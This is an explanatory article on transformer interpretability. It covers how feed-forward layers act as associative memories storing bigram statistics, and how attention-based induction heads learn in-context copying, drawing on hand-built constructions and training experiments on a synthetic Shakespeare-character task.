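# Feed-forward layers as associative memories while transformers learn in-context copying

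## Background: two ways to predict the next token

A transformer is the type of neural network used in nearly all current large language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training on a large body of text adjusts the network's parameters, or weights, to lower the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next.

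Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" twice and now reaches the word "Mrs" again. A model can predict the next word from how often each word followed "Mrs" across all its training text. It will then spread its probability over common surnames and give "Dursley" almost none. These frequencies are *global bigram statistics*, the probabilities of each next token given the current token, which are the same in every sequence. The model can also use the story itself, where "Dursley" followed "Mrs" both times, and predict "Dursley" again. This is *in-context copying*, which means predicting *b* after *a* because "*a b*" occurred earlier in the same sequence.

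Copying needs no prior knowledge of the name, so it works just as well for an invented one. It also makes mistakes that bigram statistics would not. The story is the opening of the first Harry Potter book, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses as a test text. The surname after the third "Mrs" is "Potter", so copying the earlier surname there would be a mistake.

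Theory and small-scale experiments suggest that a transformer's feed-forward layers store global statistics early in training, and that its attention layers learn to copy from the context later, often abruptly. Much of this work builds on *Birth of a Transformer* by Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023).

### The parts of a transformer

The network first replaces each token z with its embedding $w_E(z)$, a vector of d numbers. The width d is 768 in the smallest GPT-2 model and 12,288 in GPT-3 (Luisto, 2025, *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*). The embedding does not encode the token's position, so the small models in this literature add a second vector $p_t$ that depends only on the position t. (Many large models encode position in other ways.) The starting vector at position t is $x_t = w_E(z_t) + p_t$.

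From there on, each position has a running vector of d numbers, its residual stream. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the residual stream to a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers pass information to one another through it. Because the layers' results are added together, one position's vector can hold several items at once, provided they point in sufficiently different directions.

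An attention head moves information between positions. At each position t it multiplies the running vector by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and at each position s up to and including t it multiplies by $W_K$ to get a key. The dot product of query and key is a score for how relevant position s is to position t. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides them by their total, turns them into positive weights $A_{ts}$ that sum to one. The head then averages the *values* $W_V x_s$ with these weights, multiplies by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the stream at t:

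$$x_t \;\leftarrow\; x_t + \sum_{s \le t} A_{ts}\, W_O W_V\, x_s, \qquad A_{ts} \propto \exp\big((W_K x_s)\cdot(W_Q x_t)\big).$$

The four matrices affect the head's output only through two products. The key-query matrix $W_K^\top W_Q$ determines which positions the head attends to, and the value-output matrix $W_O W_V$ determines what it writes from those positions. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two can be studied separately, and most of the later work on training does so.

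A feed-forward layer processes each position separately, using the same weights for every position. In its simplest form, it is one matrix $W_F$ that adds $W_F x_t$ to the stream. The usual form is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has two matrices with a nonlinear function between them, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. MLP layers make up about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

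A feed-forward layer processes each position separately, so one applied directly to the embeddings can express only bigram statistics. After an attention layer, however, the vector at position t may contain information about many earlier tokens, which a later feed-forward layer can use. The architecture therefore allows a division of labour between attention and feed-forward layers but does not enforce one.

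The last step is the output layer, or unembedding. Every token j in the vocabulary has an output vector $w_U(j)$, and its dot product with the final running vector is that token's logit. A softmax over all the logits gives the predicted probabilities. An earlier component therefore raises the probability of token j by adding a positive multiple of $w_U(j)$ to the stream. When two components promote different tokens, their contributions to the logits add.

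### The induction circuit

Two attention heads in successive layers are enough to copy a token from the context. For example, given the sequence "a b ... a", with a at position 1, b at position 2, and a again at the final position T, the model should predict b.

The head in the first layer is a *previous-token head*. Its key-query matrix matches each position vector $p_t$ with the one before it, $p_{t-1}$, so position 2 attends to position 1 regardless of which tokens are there. Its value-output matrix maps the embedding of a to a different vector, $w_1(a)$, which the head adds to the stream at position 2. That stream now contains $w_E(b)$, which encodes that the current token is b, and $w_1(a)$, which encodes that the previous token was a. If the head added $w_E(a)$ itself, later layers could not distinguish the current token from the previous one.

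The second-layer head is the *induction head*. At position T, its query comes from $w_E(a)$, the embedding of the current token. Its key-query matrix gives a high score to keys that contain $w_1(a)$. The key at position 2 contains it, so position T attends to position 2. The value-output matrix then maps $w_E(b)$, which is in the stream at position 2, to the output vector $w_U(b)$. This raises the logit of b, and the model predicts b.

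A single layer of ordinary attention cannot do this, because the key at position 2 has to depend on the token *before* position 2, and a first-layer key depends only on its own token and position. Elhage and colleagues describe the mechanism as a key shifted one token back. In the two-layer model they analyzed, which had no MLP layers, a first-layer head supplied this shift for several induction heads in the second layer.

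They also ran the model on a random string of tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. Training statistics don't help on such a string, because any token is as likely as any other to come next. Olsson and colleagues later used this test to define an induction head as one that, on a repeated random sequence, attends to the token that came after the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raises the logit of whatever token it attends to (copying). *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) applied a similar criterion at a sequence length of 128 and found 13 to 15 induction heads in the ordinary transformers it used as a baseline, so in practice more than one head does this work.

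### Weight matrices as associative memories

Each step of the circuit needs a matrix that responds to one particular vector with another particular vector, and does this for many pairs at once. A table of bigrams needs the same thing: given the embedding of the current token, return the output vectors of its likely successors. An associative memory is a weight matrix that stores such input-output pairs as a weighted sum of outer products,

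$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^\top,$$

where the $u_i$ are input vectors, the $v_j$ are output vectors and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the strength of the association between them. The outer product $v u^\top$ is the matrix whose entry in row r and column c is the r-th number of v times the c-th number of u. Multiplied by u, it gives back v scaled by u's squared length, so for vectors of length one it gives back v exactly.

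The idea is much older than transformers. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, and Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, both proposed it, Anderson as a model of how one group of neurons might connect to another. Kohonen's analysis takes one line. If W stores the pairs $(u_i, v_i)$ with equal strength and the inputs have length one, then presenting $u_k$ gives

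$$W u_k = v_k + \sum_{i \ne k} (u_i \cdot u_k)\, v_i .$$

Kohonen called the sum on the right crosstalk. It is zero when the inputs are orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of any two different inputs is zero.

Two pairs in two dimensions show both cases. Let the memory store "Barack" → "Obama" and "Los" → "Angeles", with inputs $u_{\text{Barack}} = (1, 0)$ and $u_{\text{Los}} = (0, 1)$ and outputs $v_{\text{Obama}} = (0, 1)$ and $v_{\text{Angeles}} = (1, 0)$. The two outer products and their sum are

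$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying W by (1, 0) gives (0, 1), which is "Obama", and multiplying it by (0, 1) gives (1, 0), which is "Angeles". Recall is perfect. Now tilt the input for "Los" to (0.28, 0.96), which still has length one but has a dot product of 0.28 with "Barack". The memory becomes

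$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.28 & 0.96 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and "Barack" now returns (0.28, 1): a score of 1 for "Obama" and 0.28 for "Angeles". "Los" returns (1, 0.28). The answers are noisy, but the right one still wins.

The correct answer can lose if the associations differ in strength. Suppose training has made the "Los" association four times as strong as the other. The input "Barack" then returns (1.12, 1), so the memory outputs "Angeles". A frequent pair can thus override a rare one with a similar input vector. According to *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026), Cabannes and colleagues have worked out how token frequencies and correlated embeddings produce this interference under gradient descent.

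So a memory works better when its inputs are close to orthogonal, and random vectors in high dimensions usually are. Lecture notes from the University of Washington use random vectors whose d coordinates are each set to $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$ by a coin toss. Each vector has length exactly one, and the dot product of two of them is a sum of d terms, each $+1/d$ or $-1/d$ with equal chance. The terms mostly cancel. Their sum has mean zero and variance $d \times 1/d^2 = 1/d$, so its typical size is $1/\sqrt{d}$, about 0.036 for d = 768 and 0.009 for d = 12,288. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the same order of magnitude for directions drawn uniformly from a sphere. Only d vectors can be exactly orthogonal in d dimensions, but the number that can be nearly orthogonal grows exponentially with d.

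With exactly orthogonal inputs, a d × d memory can hold at most d associations. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) proves that with random embeddings it can hold close to d², up to logarithmic factors, if recall only requires the right output to score highest. For d = 768, d² is about 590,000, but the logarithmic factors lower the capacity by an amount that is not negligible at this size.

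Trained embeddings, however, are not random. Luisto measured the cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling to length one) between trained input embeddings in several models. The average was 0.27 in the smallest GPT-2, about the same as in the example above and more than seven times what chance would give. Across the models, it ranged from 0.02 in one version of RoBERTa to 0.53 in DistilBERT. Bietti and colleagues avoid this problem by freezing their embeddings at random values throughout training. This makes the memory picture accurate for their model, but it is one reason to be careful about applying that picture to a language model with learned embeddings.

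Under that simplification, they show that gradient descent on the next-token loss builds such sums of outer products, whose strengths change during training. If the strengths reach the logarithms of the bigram probabilities, the final softmax turns them back into the bigram distribution. A key-query matrix is also an associative memory. It pairs queries with keys, and the induction head's match between $w_E(a)$ and $w_1(a)$ is one of the associations it stores. On the account at issue, the feed-forward layer is distinguished by which associations it stores.

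### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that induction heads form abruptly during training. They followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, to gauge how much it gained from context. In models with more than one layer, the gain jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed level. (A nat is a unit of loss in natural logarithms; 0.4 nats corresponds to giving the right token about one and a half times the probability.) Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the loss curve showed a bump. One-layer models had no bump and formed no induction heads. On the Harry Potter paragraph, predictions of the "leys" in a repeated "The Dursleys" improved sharply during the window, while predictions at "Mrs Potter" became worse because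 the models now gave "Dursley" a higher probability. Olsson and colleagues named this period *the phase change*. For large models, their evidence that the heads cause the improvement was correlational, but later work still refers to the transition, including the experiments at 1 and 2.8 billion parameters in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025).

### Where the bigrams can go

Transformers must use attention to copy, since only attention can fetch a token from elsewhere in the text. It is less certain where they store bigram statistics, and a model without any feed-forward layers can still store them.

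Elhage and colleagues analyze a transformer with no layers. It embeds a token and immediately unembeds it, so its logits are given by $W_U W_E$, the product of the output and input embedding matrices. Because the model has access only to the current token, its logits can at best approximate bigram log-probabilities. The same product appears in every larger transformer, because the residual stream carries each embedding to the output layer along with whatever the other layers add. This *direct path* can affect only bigram predictions, and in larger models it tends to supply those that other components miss. Elhage and colleagues give "Barack" → "Obama" as an example.

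Attention can also store bigrams. When a head attends to its own position, its value-output matrix acts on the current token as a linear feed-forward layer would. In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) found that small transformers without feed-forward layers stored both kinds of association in an attention layer's value matrix, in separate subspaces.

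The original picture is therefore neat partly because of how the experiments were designed. Bietti and colleagues froze the input and output embeddings at random, so the direct path in their model cannot learn, and the one feed-forward layer is the natural place left for global statistics. Language models with trainable embeddings offer some independent support. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched models of up to a billion parameters for small sets of weights that reproduce bigram predictions on their own, and found them concentrated in the first MLP layer. But they kept the embeddings intact during the search, so the result covers only the weights between the embeddings and leaves open how much the direct path contributes.

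Where the bigrams are stored matters because it can affect training. All the components learn from one shared loss, and its gradient at the output is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the token that actually came next. When the stored bigrams already predict a token well, the other components receive little training signal from it. This could hinder copying if good bigram predictions leave too little error to train the attention layers. It could equally help copying, because the remaining error may be more concentrated on tokens that can only be predicted from the context. A priori argument does not settle which effect is larger, and the answer may well depend on the task.

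This raises two empirical questions. How strictly is the work divided between feed-forward layers that store statistics and attention layers that copy? And do the stored statistics affect when copying appears in training, or how abruptly it appears?

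## A transformer built by hand to hold both kinds of knowledge

Both questions make sense only if one small transformer can store global bigram statistics and also copy from its context. Bietti and colleagues show that it can by writing down weights that do both. But their network simply adds the stored prediction to the copied one, which is a difficulty because the two often disagree.

### The synthetic bigram task

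The weights solve an artificial task. A program generates sequences over a vocabulary of N tokens, using four probability distributions that stay the same throughout training. It uses $\pi_u$ for the first token, $\pi_b(\cdot\mid i)$ for the token after an ordinary token i, $\pi_q$ for choosing trigger tokens, and $\pi_o(\cdot\mid i)$ for choosing what follows a trigger i. The $\pi_b$ are the global bigram statistics. For each new sequence the program

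1. chooses K different trigger tokens $q_1, \dots, q_K$;
2. draws an output token $o_k$ for each trigger from $\pi_o(\cdot\mid q_k)$, so that two triggers may share an output;
3. draws $z_1$ from $\pi_u$ and every later token from the distribution

$$p(j\mid i) = \begin{cases} \pi_b(j\mid i) & \text{if } i \text{ is not a trigger,}\\ 1 & \text{if } i = q_k \text{ and } j = o_k,\\ 0 & \text{if } i = q_k \text{ and } j \ne o_k. \end{cases}$$

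The first step has two versions. With *fixed triggers*, the same K tokens are triggers in every sequence and only their outputs change. With *random triggers*, the program draws a new set from $\pi_q$ for each sequence, so a token can be a trigger in one sequence and an ordinary token in another.

Bietti and colleagues estimated $\pi_u$ and $\pi_b$ from the characters of a small Shakespeare corpus, which gives N = 65. They mostly drew the outputs uniformly from all 65 characters, and their main experiments used sequences of 256 characters.

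Suppose "h" is a trigger with output "b" in some sequence. Every "h" in that sequence is then followed by "b", although in Shakespeare "h" is usually followed by a vowel. A model cannot predict this "b" after the first "h", but from the second "h" onwards the context contains the answer. After an ordinary token, the context doesn't help, and the best possible prediction is $\pi_b$.

### Four matrices that solve it

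The model has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a single linear feed-forward matrix $W_F$. Both query matrices are the identity, so $W_K^\ell$ is the whole key-query matrix in layer $\ell$, and position $t$ attends to position $s$ with score $x_t^\top W_K^\ell x_s$. Three other attention matrices, $W_V^1$, $W_O^1$ and $W_V^2$, keep their random initial values. Multiplying a vector by a large random matrix gives a vector of about the same length that is nearly orthogonal to the original. The random matrices therefore give each token $k$ two more vectors, $w_1(k) = W_O^1 W_V^1 w_E(k)$ and $w_2(k) = W_V^2 w_E(k)$.

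That leaves four matrices to choose, and each is an associative memory:

$$\begin{aligned}
W_K^1 &= \sum_{t=2}^{T} p_t\, p_{t-1}^\top && \text{(previous-token matrix)}\\
W_K^2 &= \sum_{k \in Q} w_E(k)\, w_1(k)^\top && \text{(trigger-matching matrix)}\\
W_O^2 &= \sum_{k=1}^{N} w_U(k)\, w_2(k)^\top && \text{(output matrix)}\\
W_F &= \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log \pi_b(j\mid i)\; w_U(j)\, w_E(i)^\top && \text{(feed-forward matrix)}
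\end{aligned}$$

Here Q is the set of tokens that can be triggers: the fixed list, or every token that $\pi_q$ can produce.

In the example sequence "m h b o h", "h" is a trigger with output "b". The model has to predict what follows the "h" at position 5.

The two attention layers implement the induction circuit. In the first layer, the previous-token matrix matches $p_3$ with $p_2$, so position 3 gives position 2 a score of 1 and the other positions about 0. If the softmax is sharp enough, the head adds only $w_1(\text{h})$ to the $w_E(\text{b})$ already at position 3.

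In the second layer, the trigger-matching matrix matches the $w_E(\text{h})$ at position 5 with that $w_1(\text{h})$. The value matrix $W_V^2$ turns the $w_E(\text{b})$ at position 3 into $w_2(\text{b})$, and the output matrix turns this into $w_U(\text{b})$.

The feed-forward matrix then responds to $w_E(\text{h})$ in the stream at position 5 by adding $\log \pi_b(j\mid \text{h})\, w_U(j)$ for every token j. It barely responds to the $w_U(\text{b})$ from the induction head, because that vector is nearly orthogonal to all the input embeddings. After unembedding, each token j has the logit $\log \pi_b(j\mid\text{h})$, and the induction head adds an extra amount to the logit of "b".

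This clean trace depends on two idealisations. The first is that the softmax is sharp. With the strengths of one used above, the previous token at position 256 gets a weight of e/(e + 255), or about 1%. Multiplying $W_K^1$ by 10 raises this to about 99%, and Bietti and colleagues point out that rescaling the two key-query matrices can make the attention as sharp as needed.

The construction also assumes that embeddings are exactly orthogonal. At the width of 128 used in most of the paper's experiments, the dot product of two random embeddings typically has a magnitude of about 0.09. That is small compared with a single association of strength one, but $W_F$ adds up 65 log-probabilities for each input token, many of them near −7. Their combined crosstalk in one logit is typically around 0.09 × √65 × 7, or about 5, which would ruin the stored distribution. Other strengths can remove this error,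 because 65 random vectors in 128 dimensions are linearly independent, but the formula for $W_F$ does not provide them. As written, the formula is accurate only in much wider models.

### When the two predictions disagree

Let the stored bigram probability of the copied token be p, and let the induction head add s to its logit. Without the head, the copied token has probability p and all the others together have 1 − p. Adding s multiplies the copied token's share by $e^s$ before normalisation, so its new probability is

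$$\frac{p\,e^{s}}{1-p+p\,e^{s}}.$$

The head multiplies the copied token's odds, p/(1 − p), by $e^s$, so the token's probability reaches one half when s = ln((1 − p)/p).

| Stored probability p | s needed for 50% | s needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 6.8 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 13.8 |

A token can become the most likely one at a slightly smaller s than it needs to reach a probability of one half. If the stored table gives "e" a probability of 0.6 after "h" and "b" a probability of 0.01, "b" overtakes "e" at s = ln 60, or about 4.1, and reaches one half at about 4.6.

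When triggers are fixed, they never behave like ordinary tokens, so their stored bigrams are never the right prediction. Bietti and colleagues therefore leave the triggers out of the sum over i in $W_F$. The feed-forward layer then gives every token the same logit after a trigger, which amounts to a stored probability of 1/65. An s of 4.2 raises any copied token's probability to one half, and an s of 8.8 raises it to 99%. The uniform distribution is also the best prediction at a trigger's first occurrence when the outputs are uniform.

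Even so, the head affects predictions after ordinary tokens, where it should have no effect. Nothing matches in the trigger-matching matrix there, so all scores are about zero and attention spreads evenly over the context. The head adds s times each token's share of the context to that token's logit. With s = 8.8, the logit of a character that makes up a tenth of the context rises by 0.88, which multiplies its odds by 2.4. The feed-forward matrix could subtract the average of this term, but not its variation between sequences.

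This shortcut doesn't work when triggers are random. The feed-forward matrix must keep the bigrams of every token, because any token may be an ordinary one in the next sequence. The trigger-matching matrix must also cover every token, so the head copies after any repeated token, even one that isn't a trigger. Suppose s is 9.2, enough to raise a pair with p = 0.0001 to one half. If an ordinary token has appeared once before, followed by a token whose stored probability is 0.1, the model gives that successor a probability of 99.9% instead of 10%.

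No constant s is right for both rare and common successors. Suppose the program draws 5 random triggers uniformly from the 65 characters and draws their outputs uniformly too. Before the model sees any text, the odds that "h" is a trigger are 5 to 60. One occurrence of "h b" multiplies these odds by $\pi_o(\text{b}\mid\text{h})/\pi_b(\text{b}\mid\text{h})$. If "b" almost never follows "h" in Shakespeare, with p = 0.0001, "h" is now 93% likely to be a trigger, and the model should copy. If p were 0.3, the probability would be under half a percent, and the model should keep its stored 0.3. The head would therefore have to add nearly 12 to the logit in the rare case and almost nothing in the common one. A constant s of 4.6 instead raises the common successor to 98% and the rare one only to 1%.

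The linear feed-forward layer cannot supply the missing adjustment because it acts on $w_E(\text{h})$ and on the copied $w_U(\text{b})$ separately and adds the results. It can strengthen or weaken copying of "b" in general, but not specifically after "h". An MLP can do this because, as Bietti and colleagues note, a nonlinear layer can respond to a *set* of embeddings. For example, a hidden unit that adds up the amounts of $w_E(\text{h})$ and $w_U(\text{b})$ in the stream, subtracts 1.5 and sets negative results to zero is active only if both are present at strength one. Doing this for every pair of characters would take 65², or 4,225, hidden units, although a trained network might need fewer.

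Trained models seem to settle the conflict case by case. According to Bietti and colleagues, the models usually favour the copied token unless it is already among the top stored predictions. That agrees with the calculation above, but the four hand-set matrices do not produce this behaviour.

### The associative memory transformer

Wang and Sato (2024) study the hand-built model itself in *Understanding Knowledge Hijack Mechanism in In-context Learning through Associative Memory*. They are concerned with language models that fail to use information in a prompt or rely on it too much. They define an *associative memory transformer* as a two-layer transformer that uses the matrices above but handles position differently, and they calculate its logits for particular prompts.

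They first have to repair the feed-forward matrix, because many pairs of characters never occur in the training data and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. With that entry in $W_F$, the model could never predict such a pair, however often it appeared in the context, and a computer could not store the entry. Wang and Sato replace each zero probability with a small positive number ε. Leaving unseen pairs out of the sum would be worse, because their logit would be zero, which is higher than that of any pair with a stored probability below one. The choice of ε determines how strongly the head must act to copy a new pair. For the pair's probability to reach one half, s must be 9.2 if ε is 0.0001 and 18.4 if ε is 10⁻⁸.

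Their first result concerns a prompt that ends in q and contains "q v₁" and "q v₂" once each, with v₁ at position t₁ and v₂ at a later position t₂. With every association at strength one, the logits are

$$\xi_{v_1} = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\!\Big(\frac{e}{t_1+e-1}\Big) + \log\pi_b(v_1\mid q), \qquad
\xi_{v_2} = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\!\Big(\frac{1+e}{t_2+e-1}\Big) + \log\pi_b(v_2\mid q),$$

where Z normalises the second layer's softmax. The fraction e/(t₁ + e − 1) is the weight that position t₁ gives its predecessor in the first layer. The numerator for v₂ is larger by one because position t₂ also gives a little weight to the earlier q.

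The copying terms are tiny because Z is at least as large as the number of tokens. In a prompt of 256 tokens, each copying term is below 0.01, whereas the stored term for a pair with probability 0.1 is −2.3. Wang and Sato conclude that such a model is unlikely to complete patterns from its context, even though it contains an induction head. Sharper attention alone would not help much. The attention weights sum to one, so an output matrix of strength one can add at most 1 to a logit, which would raise a token's probability from 1% to 2.7%. Copying therefore requires a circuit that is strong enough relative to the stored statistics.

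When neither pair occurs in the training data, their stored terms are equal, so the positions determine which token has the higher logit. The later token does if e(t₂ − t₁) is less than t₁ + e − 1. For t₁ = 100, this holds for gaps of up to 37 tokens. This preference serves no purpose in the task and comes only from the first layer's diffuse attention.

They also remark that global knowledge in this model only suppresses unlikely tokens and never promotes one, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. This is true of the raw logits, but global knowledge can still make a token more likely, because a softmax depends only on differences between logits. Relative to a uniform guess over 65 characters, a stored probability of 0.6 raises a token's logit by 3.7.

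To give copying a chance, they multiply the previous-token, trigger-matching and output matrices by factors τ₁, τ₂ and τ₃. With τ₁ and τ₂ large, both heads attend sharply and the logit of a token v becomes approximately

$$\xi_v \approx \log\pi_b(v\mid q) + \tau_3\,\frac{f(v)}{\sum_{v'} f(v')},$$

where f(v) counts how often "q v" occurs in the prompt. (A prompt that starts with q needs a correction, because position 1 has no predecessor and attends to itself, which creates a false match.) Positions no longer matter. The s of the earlier calculation is τ₃ times the share of q's earlier occurrences that preceded v.

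The formula depends on each successor's share of the occurrences, so twenty occurrences of "h b" add exactly as much to the logit of "b" as one does, although twenty identical successors are far better evidence that "h" is a trigger. A second successor weakens copying. Suppose the stored favourite has a probability of 0.6 and the two competing successors 0.01 each, so that copying must add more than 4.1 to a successor's logit for it to overtake the favourite. With τ₃ = 6, a single successor gets the full 6 and the model copies it, but two equally frequent successors get 3 each and the model falls back on its stored favourite. If only v₁ and v₂ have followed q in the prompt, the output must be one of them or the most probable other token in the stored table.

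They tested this on a trained two-layer model. They built the training data from pairs of capitals and countries, such as "Tokyo Japan", adding ten false countries for each capital and five random triggers in each sequence. The test prompts contained one capital with two successors, B₁ and B₂, neither of which the model had learned for that capital. Over 1,000 prompts, the model predicted B₁ more often as B₁'s share grew, and its preference switched from B₂ to B₁ where the counts were nearly equal. The model answered from stored knowledge more often when the counts were equal, as the formula allows.

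Such answers were also more frequent when one successor had almost all the occurrences, which is harder to explain. The paper's explanation requires B₁ and B₂ to have different stored values, but the construction gives all unseen pairs the same value, log ε. So the trained model's behaviour broadly follows the formula, but its stored values must differ from the hand-built ones.

### Position

In the original construction, the previous-token matrix needs a separate association for each position, 255 of them for a sequence of 256 tokens. Wang and Sato use a *relative* positional encoding instead, which represents distance from the current token. The key for position s, as used by position t, is $w_E(z_s) + r_{s-t}$, and the query is just $w_E(z_t)$. The previous-token matrix becomes

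$$W_K^1 = \sum_{k \in Q} w_E(k)\, r_{-1}^\top ,$$

so each token's embedding matches whatever lies one step back, anywhere in the sequence. The sum must include the tokens that can follow a trigger, since it is at their positions that the head has to attend backwards. With random triggers this is no restriction, because Q usually covers the whole vocabulary.

The change to relative encoding affects learning. Bietti and colleagues analyse a simplified setting in which one gradient step on the absolute version gives the association between positions t and t − 1 a strength that shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Wang and Sato prove that with relative encoding, the learned strength is the same at every position and for every token.

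They then trained both versions on sequences of 256 characters, without a feed-forward matrix and with the loss restricted to trigger outputs. The relative model stored over 90% of the desired previous-token associations. The absolute model lacked most of those in the second half of the sequence, beyond position 128. If a trigger first appears late in a sequence, such a model cannot use the context to connect it with its output.

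A separate test used models trained on 128 characters and evaluated on 256. The absolute model's accuracy fell from 82.8% on the first 128 positions to 79.3% over all 256, while the relative model's rose from 87.3% to 89.7%. This comparison is less informative because the absolute model had not been trained on the later position vectors. The relative version's first head depends on recognising the current token, so the circuit fails on tokens that were absent from training, where absolute positions would still work. The paper also gives a three-layer construction that needs no positional encoding, because its first layer computes each token's position from a marker at the start of the sequence.

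### What the construction leaves open

These results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Many other weights would make the same predictions. For example, adding a constant to all the stored logits of one token leaves every probability unchanged. The construction also doesn't fix its strengths, which determine whether the model copies at all when the triggers are random. Bietti and colleagues call their four matrices a hypothetical model and compare them with the matrices that training produces.

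## Training experiments: bigrams first, copying later

Bietti and colleagues first checked that ordinary training can solve the bigram task. They trained a standard two-layer transformer, with single-head attention and MLPs, and scored it on the outputs of triggers that had already occurred in the sequence. It predicted over 99% of them correctly with fixed triggers and 95% with random ones. A one-layer model predicted about 55% correctly.

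Chance accuracy is 1/65, or 1.5%, so even the one-layer model was using a lot of information from the context. It was probably detecting frequent tokens. An output token follows its trigger every time, which makes it unusually common in its sequence. A single attention layer can pick out common tokens, but it cannot reliably identify which of them came after a particular trigger.

The attention patterns of the two-layer model matched the two versions of the hand-built circuit. The second head was active mainly for the triggers when they were fixed, and for any repeated token when the triggers were random.

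### Reading the matrices during training

Most of the other experiments use the simplified model from the previous section, in which training changes only the previous-token, trigger-matching, output and feed-forward matrices. Each training step uses 512 new sequences of 256 characters, so memorising them would not help.

Bietti and colleagues followed the three attention matrices with *memory recall probes*. A probe takes the list M of pairs (u, v) that a matrix should store according to the hand-built solution, and computes the fraction that the trained matrix Ŵ recalls:

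$$R(\hat W) = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(u,v)\in M} \mathbf{1}\big[\, v^\top \hat W u \text{ is the highest score among all candidate outputs} \,\big].$$

For example, the probe feeds the output matrix the vector $w_2(k)$ of each character k and checks whether $w_U(k)$ scores highest among the 65 output vectors. It doesn't measure the strength of the association, so a matrix can have perfect recall and still add too little to the right logit to change the model's prediction.

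They measured how far the feed-forward matrix's predictions were from the true bigrams $\pi_b$ using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. They passed each character's embedding through the feed-forward matrix alone, turned the logits into probabilities, and averaged the divergence over all characters. With random triggers, the true bigrams are only approximately the right target, because "h" is sometimes a trigger and the best prediction from "h" alone mixes the Shakespeare bigrams with a small share of uniform outputs.

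When all four matrices trained together, this divergence and the loss on ordinary tokens both dropped within the early iterations. Part of the attention mechanism also learned early, since its output matrix improved quickly at first, but this barely helped the in-context predictions. Accurate copying came only after the slower key-query matrices, which determine where the model attends, had improved.

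### The freezing experiment

The joint run shows which matrices improve first, but not which ones depend on others. To find that out, Bietti and colleagues removed the feed-forward matrix, used five random triggers per sequence, and counted only the loss on trigger outputs after the first occurrence. They then froze different combinations of the three attention matrices until step 300, when the model had trained on about 39 million characters.

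With the output matrix frozen, the key-query matrices learned nothing. As long as the output matrix is random, attending to the right position adds a random vector to the residual stream. Better attention therefore does not raise the correct token's logit, so the gradient does not consistently favor it.

The output matrix, by contrast, can learn by itself. While the key-query matrices are random, attention spreads almost evenly over the context, and the head receives an average of all the tokens so far. The correct output token is always in that average, while any other token appears only at its usual rate. Over many sequences, this small excess is enough to link each character's $w_2(k)$ to its $w_U(k)$. In a separate calculation, tens of thousands of characters were enough for an estimate resembling a single gradient step to pick up useful signal, and this was easier in wider models. In-context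 accuracy stayed poor, however, because an average over the context does not show which token followed the trigger.

The trigger-matching key-query matrix was easier to learn with the previous-token matrix frozen than the previous-token matrix was with the trigger-matching matrix frozen. Learning both together worked better still. The first result is surprising because the trigger-matching matrix is supposed to use what the previous-token head writes. However, even an untrained first head writes a faint average of all earlier tokens, so positions after a trigger contain a trace of it that the second layer can match, while positions before it do not.

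The transformer learns the circuit from end to beginning, starting with the output matrix, then trigger matching, and finally the previous-token head. Bietti and colleagues call this top-down learning and prove a version of it for a simpler setting.

Because this model had no feed-forward layer, the experiment also shows that copying can form without stored bigrams. It provides less evidence about whether stored bigrams help by concentrating the remaining error on trigger outputs, because the experimenters manually removed the ordinary tokens from the loss.

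The previous-token matrix learned the first 64 positions much faster than later ones, which were still weaker after training. Later positions probably receive little gradient because a trigger's first appearance usually comes early in the sequence, and finding that appearance is enough to copy the trigger's output. Some associations in the trigger-matching matrix were also weaker after training, apparently those of capital letters, which are rarely chosen as triggers.

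### How the data change the speed of copying

The model learned copying more slowly when each sequence had fewer triggers, when only rarer characters were used as fixed triggers, and when triggers were chosen at random instead of fixed. The experiment on rarer triggers compared the most common character with the sixth to tenth most common, which still appear often.

The probes suggest different causes. With few or rarer triggers, the output matrix was slow, presumably because the data contained fewer trigger outputs to learn from. With random triggers, the delay was more in the key-query matrices, since the trigger-matching matrix then has to cover every possible trigger. (The comparison flatters fixed triggers a little, because the probe for that matrix tests only the triggers in use.)

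The distribution of the outputs affected how well copying generalised. Bietti and colleagues trained one model on outputs drawn uniformly from all 65 characters and another on outputs drawn from the trigger's own bigram distribution, then tested each on both kinds. The uniform model did well on both, but the bigram model was less accurate on uniform outputs, so it had learned to copy likely successors better than unlikely ones. Its output and trigger-matching matrices were also worse than the uniform model's, while its previous-token matrix was about as good.

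One explanation they offer is that uniform outputs are more diverse, so the model is trained to output every character. The other is that the feed-forward layer already predicts many of the bigram outputs, which may leave too little gradient to train the induction head. For example, if the stored probability of "e" after "h" is 0.6, the error when "e" does come next is only 0.4, whereas for a character with a stored probability of 0.0001 it is almost 1.

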